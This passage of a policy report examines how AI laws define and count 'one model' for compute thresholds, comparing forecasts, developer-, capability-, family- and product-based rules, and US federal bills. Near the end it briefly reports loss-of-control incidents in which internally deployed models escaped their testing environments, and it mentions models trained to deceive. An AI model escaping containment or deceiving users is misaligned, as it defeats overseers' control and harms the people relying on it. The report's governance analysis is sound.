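Double counting would matter most to someone using these laws to measure total AI training. The compute of California's three frontier models adds up to 6.1 × 10^26 operations, but the companies performed about 2.2 × 10^26, including the work on the student.

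Some duties also overlap between jurisdictions. A serious incident involving the large model could require separate reports to the European Commission, California and New York. New York's office may accept compliance with a designated federal rule in place of its own reporting rule, but New York's act has no similar provision for California's rule.

The results also depend on which company does the fine-tuning. If A had done B's fine-tuning itself, the number of models would be the same on the most natural reading of each law, but A would be responsible for the fine-tuned model under every law.

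### How many models will cross the thresholds?

Across the whole market, the number of models above a threshold is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number above 10^26 FLOP in four steps:

1. It estimates the compute of the largest training run each year from investment in hardware, the computing power each dollar buys and the length of the run.
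2. It spreads other models below that maximum, following the pattern since 2010, and adjusts for how many models are likely to be near the top.
3. It projects how many notable models developers will publish each year. "Notable" models include those that set records, attract many citations or have many users.
4. It draws that number of models at random from the distribution and counts those above the threshold.

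In the median scenario, the running total rises from about 10 models at the start of 2026 to 30 a year later, 80 at the start of 2028 and 235 by 2030. In a conservative scenario, where investment levels off, the total is 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. In an aggressive scenario, with a trillion-dollar computing cluster in 2030, it is 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030.

To test the method, Epoch AI used only data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would exceed each of four thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by an average of five models, or 8.5 with data only up to 2019. The test used the past trend in training compute instead of deriving the trend from investment, so it did not check every step of the method.

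*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast from the research organisation GovAI, also models how releases will spread across amounts of compute. Its summary projects 103 to 306 foundation models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The two forecasts start from the same Epoch AI dataset, so they share its gaps and its way of counting.

### What the actual counts show

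Epoch AI's list of known models above 10^25 FLOP contains 33 entries, and another 22 models might belong on it. The list stops in mid-2025, so it can't show whether the projection of 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 is on track. Only two entries on the list had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. For Claude Opus 4, however, Epoch AI considered anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible.

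Many of the 33 estimates are rough because developers publish so little. Epoch AI labels nine of them high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure. OpenAI's o1, for example, is on the list because OpenAI had enough hardware and had probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. For some other models, Epoch AI inferred the compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2.

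The dataset also covers small models less completely than large ones. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, the EU's lower threshold, but only 156 of them were notable. A forecast based on notable models would miss more than half of the known models near that threshold. The dataset covers models near the frontier better because record-breaking models are usually notable, but it leaves out models that companies keep secret.

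### What the datasets count as one model

Epoch AI's projection counts distinct training runs and does not count later training separately. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model, for instance, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Under this convention, the invented family has one model above 10^26 FLOP, compared with three under California's definition. The student is a second model, but it is below 10^25 FLOP.

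When Epoch AI published the projection, it warned that its way of counting models might be narrower than the EU's, because of a rule in the draft guidelines on a provider's modifications to its own models. The Commission later dropped that rule, so the EU's way of counting is now closer to Epoch AI's.

The list of 33 models is harder to reconcile with this convention. It leaves out variants of Llama 3.1 405B but counts GPT-4o, o1 and o3 separately. If OpenAI made o1 and o3 by training GPT-4o further, the DeepSeek rule would count all three as one model and reduce the list to 31. Outsiders often can't apply the rule because they don't know which base model a developer used.

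Changing the unit affects the total much more. The table regroups the same 33 entries by different units. Its last row assumes that each model has one quantised copy and one fine-tuned version from another company, as the large model in the invented family does.

| Unit | Number above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Developer | 12 |
| Brand name, such as Claude, Gemini or Sora | 15 |
| Entry in Epoch AI's list | 33 |
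| Set of weights, with two variants per entry | 99 |

If the same ratios held above 10^26 FLOP, the 30 models projected for the start of 2027 would count as about 14 brands or 90 sets of weights. Two variants per model is a low assumption for open-weight models, since a frontier model that became as popular as Llama would have thousands of sets of weights that meet California's definition.

The Center for Data Innovation uses Epoch AI's projection to argue that a threshold meant for a handful of models will soon cover a couple of hundred. This criticism is fair if regulators have to examine every model. In the projection's median scenario, about 50 models cross 10^26 FLOP during 2027. If one team needs 20 working days per model, four or five teams could examine them all in a year, but regulators would need about 13 teams if they had to examine three sets of weights for each model. The number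 of companies with duties would grow more slowly than the number of models or sets of weights, because one developer often has several models. California requires one safety framework from each large developer, however many frontier models it has.

Regulators could also raise the thresholds. The European Commission can adjust the EU's figure through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department review the American figure at least every two years but would allow only increases. An increase could make sense as the number of models grows, but more efficient training could justify a decrease. Estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year, so matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today might take only 2 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 a year from now.

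Even a threshold of 10^27 FLOP would cover more than 100 models by 2030 in Epoch AI's median scenario. It would cover none of the models in the invented family, although their capabilities would be unchanged.

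## Would it be better to regulate something other than the single model?

Moving a compute threshold changes how many models a law covers, but the law still depends on where one model ends and the next begins. Legislators could reduce that dependence by attaching duties to the developer, to what a model can do, to a family of related models, or to the product people use. They could also let providers decide what counts as one model.

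The per-model threshold has advantages over all of these. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that training compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators can also use scaling laws, which relate compute to performance, to roughly predict what a training run will produce and prepare for it. Caputo expects this advantage to weaken as progress depends less on larger pre-training runs.

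### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models. Its sample law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law could cover everything such a company does, including its security and internal use of AI.

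Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a drug doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise a bank as a whole because a failure inside it can make its products risky overnight. Some of an AI developer's risks, such as the theft of a secret training method, don't come from any one model. Others come from combining models. For example, a developer might have a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it, and connecting the two could be more dangerous than using either alone.

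This approach also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. A developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or deploying. It would also report any decision likely to greatly increase capability or create a substantial risk of severe harm. These requirements would apply whether the developer called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

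Developer-based rules therefore work better than a per-model threshold for ensembles, routers, students and agents that one large company builds for itself, but worse when a small company modifies a large developer's model, distils it or builds an agent on it. In the invented product family, a spending test could cover A's student, which California's law misses, but not B's fine-tuned model or C's agent.

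A small company can also train a capable model from scratch. At the earlier price of $2 per processor-hour, $900 million would pay for eight training runs of 10^26 operations, so a company with few other costs could do all eight and stay below the $1 billion trigger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training would cost only about $11 million at that price. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if highly dangerous capabilities spread to many companies behind the frontier, and they have no good answer for regulating those companies. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear in their models first.

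A developer might also try to split its spending, for example by dividing $1.8 billion equally among three subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier developers. Their reply is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for a start-up that a large company funds but doesn't control.

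### Why revenue is a poor substitute for spending

California and New York already take a developer's size into account, but only to add duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This revenue test reduces the burden on small firms, but it does not cover a large developer whose models all stay below 10^26 operations.

Revenue is also a poor measure of a research company that depends on investors' money. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the federal FRONTIER Act, calls this the "Ilya loophole". The name presumably refers to Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024 without a product.

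The July text of the FRONTIER Act narrows this loophole by counting spending. Under the version from the U.S. House of Representatives, a "large" frontier developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. For "very large" developers, the figures are $10 billion and $5 billion. Because a company must meet both thresholds, a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. The bill also counts affiliates, but its definition of an affiliate covers only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a subsidiary the developer owns directly, which is probably a drafting mistake.

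### Regulating by capability

A capability-based law would cover a model because of what it can do, regardless of how its developer made it. The EU already defines its higher class of models by their "high-impact capabilities", and compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Center for Data Innovation wants the US Congress to go further. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks and update it regularly.

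This would remove some odd results of counting compute. Two equally capable student models would have the same legal status, even if one developer pruned a large model and the other started from random weights. A regulator could also test an ensemble or an agent as a whole, without having to decide how to add up its training compute.

A definition that is updated as models improve can track either the most advanced models or the dangerous ones, and these groups can diverge. Suppose a model can give serious help with a biological weapon when it scores 50 on some test, and the best current model scores 60. If the best score rises to 80 a year later, a definition based on the most advanced models might no longer cover the model that scores 60, even though it is as dangerous as before. A fixed cut-off of 50 would still cover it, but more models would pass that cut-off each year. The Center for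 Data Innovation wants a definition that follows the relevant capabilities and also keeps the category small, which will be impossible once dangerous capabilities become common.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a mandatory testing requirement would only be effective to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It notes that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

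Private testing depends heavily on who chooses and pays the testers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft bill by Anthropic that would let laboratories pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The draft had no licensing for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI objected that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

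If a test result determines whether a law applies, developers have a reason to avoid high scores. Suppose a law covers models that solve at least 50 of 100 dangerous tasks, and a model's true success rate is 55 percent. The model would score below 50 about 13 percent of the time by chance. If the developer could run three such tests with new tasks and submit the lowest score, the chance of escaping the law would rise to 35 percent. The developer could also use a weak scaffold, or not test for the capability at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the last point, and warn that a capability trigger could discourage the research that the public currently relies on to learn about AI risks.

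Timing is an even harder problem, because a developer can estimate compute before training starts but can measure capabilities only once there is something to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some dangerous properties to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. A regulator could require tests on intermediate snapshots, but it would first need a reason to demand them, and the obvious reason would be expected compute or spending. Capability tests therefore work better as a correction to an early trigger based on compute or spending than as a replacement for it.

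Capability tests handle student models, ensembles and agents better than a per-model threshold does. They could also catch a modified model that gained dangerous abilities from little training, if somebody tested it. They do worse with behaviour changes that are easy to make, because a model that no longer refuses harmful requests can have exactly the same capabilities as before. For routed products, regulators would still have to decide whether to test each model or the whole product.

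### Regulating a family of models

A regulator could instead keep one file for each base model and record in it every model that developers make from that base. Each entry would list the new model's parents, the method used to make it, the added compute and the responsible company. A merged model would have two or more parents, and a distilled model's entry would name its teacher model. The July FRONTIER Act's public register lists developers, not models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

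A family file would record facts that are lost when each model is counted separately. In the earlier chain of three companies, for example, the file would show that the total compute had passed the EU's systemic-risk threshold, even though no company had clearly become a provider. It would also show when two merged models shared a base, so that nobody counted the base twice. If a tester found a dangerous flaw in the base, the regulator would know which descendants to check.

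The file's usefulness would depend on the information people put in it. Someone who removes a model's safeguards has no reason to register the modified model, so a regulator would need a way to identify unregistered descendants. Researchers have developed two kinds of test for doing so.

The first compares weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two separately trained networks are unlikely to have similar features in the same positions. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the positions of a model's internal units without changing what the model computes. They then check whether the original arrangement resembles the other model more than the shuffled ones do. If the models are unrelated, the original has a 1 in 100 chance of being a closer match than all of 99 shuffled copies. Their tests correctly identified every related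 pair among 210 pairs of open models.

The second kind needs only the models' outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) checks whether a suspected descendant's outputs match those of its supposed parent more often than unrelated models' outputs do. In tests on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the method found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of its positive results were correct.

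With those error rates, most of the models flagged in a regulator's search could be unrelated, because descendants may be rare among the models tested. Suppose a test detects 85 percent of descendants and wrongly flags 5 percent of unrelated models. If half of 1,000 models are descendants, the test flags 425 models correctly and 25 by mistake. If only 20 are descendants, it flags 17 correctly and 49 by mistake, so about three in four flagged models would be unrelated. Output tests are therefore better for choosing which models to investigate than for proving a violation.

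Weight tests provide stronger evidence, but they require access to both models' weights. They also can't identify a student model that started from its own random weights. Its answers might resemble its teacher's, but could also resemble those of any model trained on similar text.

Family files handle modified, merged and quantised models better than a per-model threshold does. They handle student models better only if developers declare the teacher model. They add little for routers and ensembles of unrelated models, and they leave out what an agent's scaffold contributes unless builders must register agents too. They could also become a burden, since Llama alone had tens of thousands of derivatives by late 2024. A regulator could require full entries only for models that are widely used, were modified with more than a certain amount of compute or have changed safeguards. Even a complete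 file would not show which company has to act on it.

### Regulating the product or its use

Rules could instead apply to deployed products, which are what people encounter. A regulator could test a chatbot with its router, fallback models and filters, or an agent with its tools. The company that controls the combination would be responsible for it, as the Chinese courts decided in the two cases about obscene chatbots. This approach works better for routers, ensembles and agents than a per-model threshold does, and it doesn't matter whether a model inside the product is a distilled student model or somebody else's fine-tuned version.

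Some laws regulate particular uses of AI. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required developers, distributors and larger business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments when a system could materially affect access to jobs, loans or other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its definition of a decision was so broad that a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A narrower law could avoid that result, but legislators would still have to predict which uses of a general-purpose model are dangerous.

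Use-based rules also place duties on people who may be unable to carry them out. If training has given a model a tendency to deceive, a bank that uses it to answer customers' questions probably can't detect or correct this, because the developer has the training records and the weights.

A model can also cause harm before it is part of any product. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and asked for more scrutiny of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually sceptical of regulation, also describes recent incidents in which internally deployed models escaped their testing environments. A law that applies only once a customer has access would apply too late in these cases.

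Legislators can define use to include a developer's own use. The July FRONTIER Act does this in part. It would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and it would let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But a rule that covers a model still in training is no longer a rule about products. Deployment rules also work less well than a per-model threshold when a developer publishes only weights, because there may be no finished product to test and no operator to hold responsible.

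### Letting providers draw the boundary

Holtman and Ze Shen Chin, a co-author of Sun and colleagues' paper on definitions, propose that providers declare in their documentation where a model's boundary lies, with a rule against gaps. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest something similar for model specs, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. A developer could divide its models and systems however it liked, as long as an up-to-date spec covered every one it had made available to the public.

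This approach draws on developers' knowledge of how their products fit together, and a regulator doesn't have to write a new definition for each new architecture. Suppose a product has a large model, a quantised copy, a student model, a router and a trained filter. The provider could describe the first two in one document and the student in another, but it would break the rule against gaps if neither document covered the router or the filter. The same method works for MoP, the design that switches between two paths inside one network. Either way of dividing it would be acceptable if the documents covered both paths.

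Providers might still choose boundaries that suit them. A company could declare two models to keep each one's compute total below a threshold, then call them one model so that a single safety test covers both. There is some reason to suspect this because, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and no outside standard stopped them.

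The best protection is to make little depend on the declaration. A developer already covered by a spending test gains nothing by splitting a model in two on paper. Declared boundaries therefore fit well with Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal and badly with a compute threshold. A regulator could also require the same boundary for compute, testing and incident reports, ask for written reasons when it changes, and keep the power to redraw it. It should judge test coverage separately, since describing two models in one document doesn't show that they are equally safe.

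With those limits, declared boundaries handle ensembles, routers, and a provider's own student models and agents better than a fixed definition of a model does. They work less well for models that pass between companies. Company A's documents would cover only the model up to the weights it published, and if company B had no duty to declare anything, the rule against gaps would not cover B's changes. The same problem arises with agents built by outsiders.

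### What the federal bills choose

The main bills in Congress start from powerful models or systems and then add duties for developers, so none relies on only one of these alternatives. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three current bills: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the testing programme in an older bill, the 2025 Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The table takes the FRONTIER Act's thresholds from the July text.

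| Bill | What it regulates | Who tests or assesses | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for developers that spend and earn more | Licensed private organisations, for very large developers | Continuing assessment of the developer |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models, which need a licence | Independent verification organisations | Before release |
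| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models and the pace of their development | Government evaluators inside the companies | Before internal or external deployment |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers whose systems exceed a compute threshold | An Energy Department programme | Before release |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to entity-based regulation. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports it because private verifiers would assess whether each very large developer's safety framework is adequate, and the law would contain few technical standards that could go out of date. But the Act would cover a company only if it had trained a frontier model, so coverage would still depend on where one model ends and another begins.

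The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI an unusual power to limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or how many resources the developer puts into frontier models. A regulator could limit a company's total computing power for research without counting its models. A limit on capability growth would still need a starting point for comparison, such as the company's best model from three months earlier.

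According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. If one of these bills passed, a developer might therefore have to apply a federal definition and still count its frontier models separately for California and New York.
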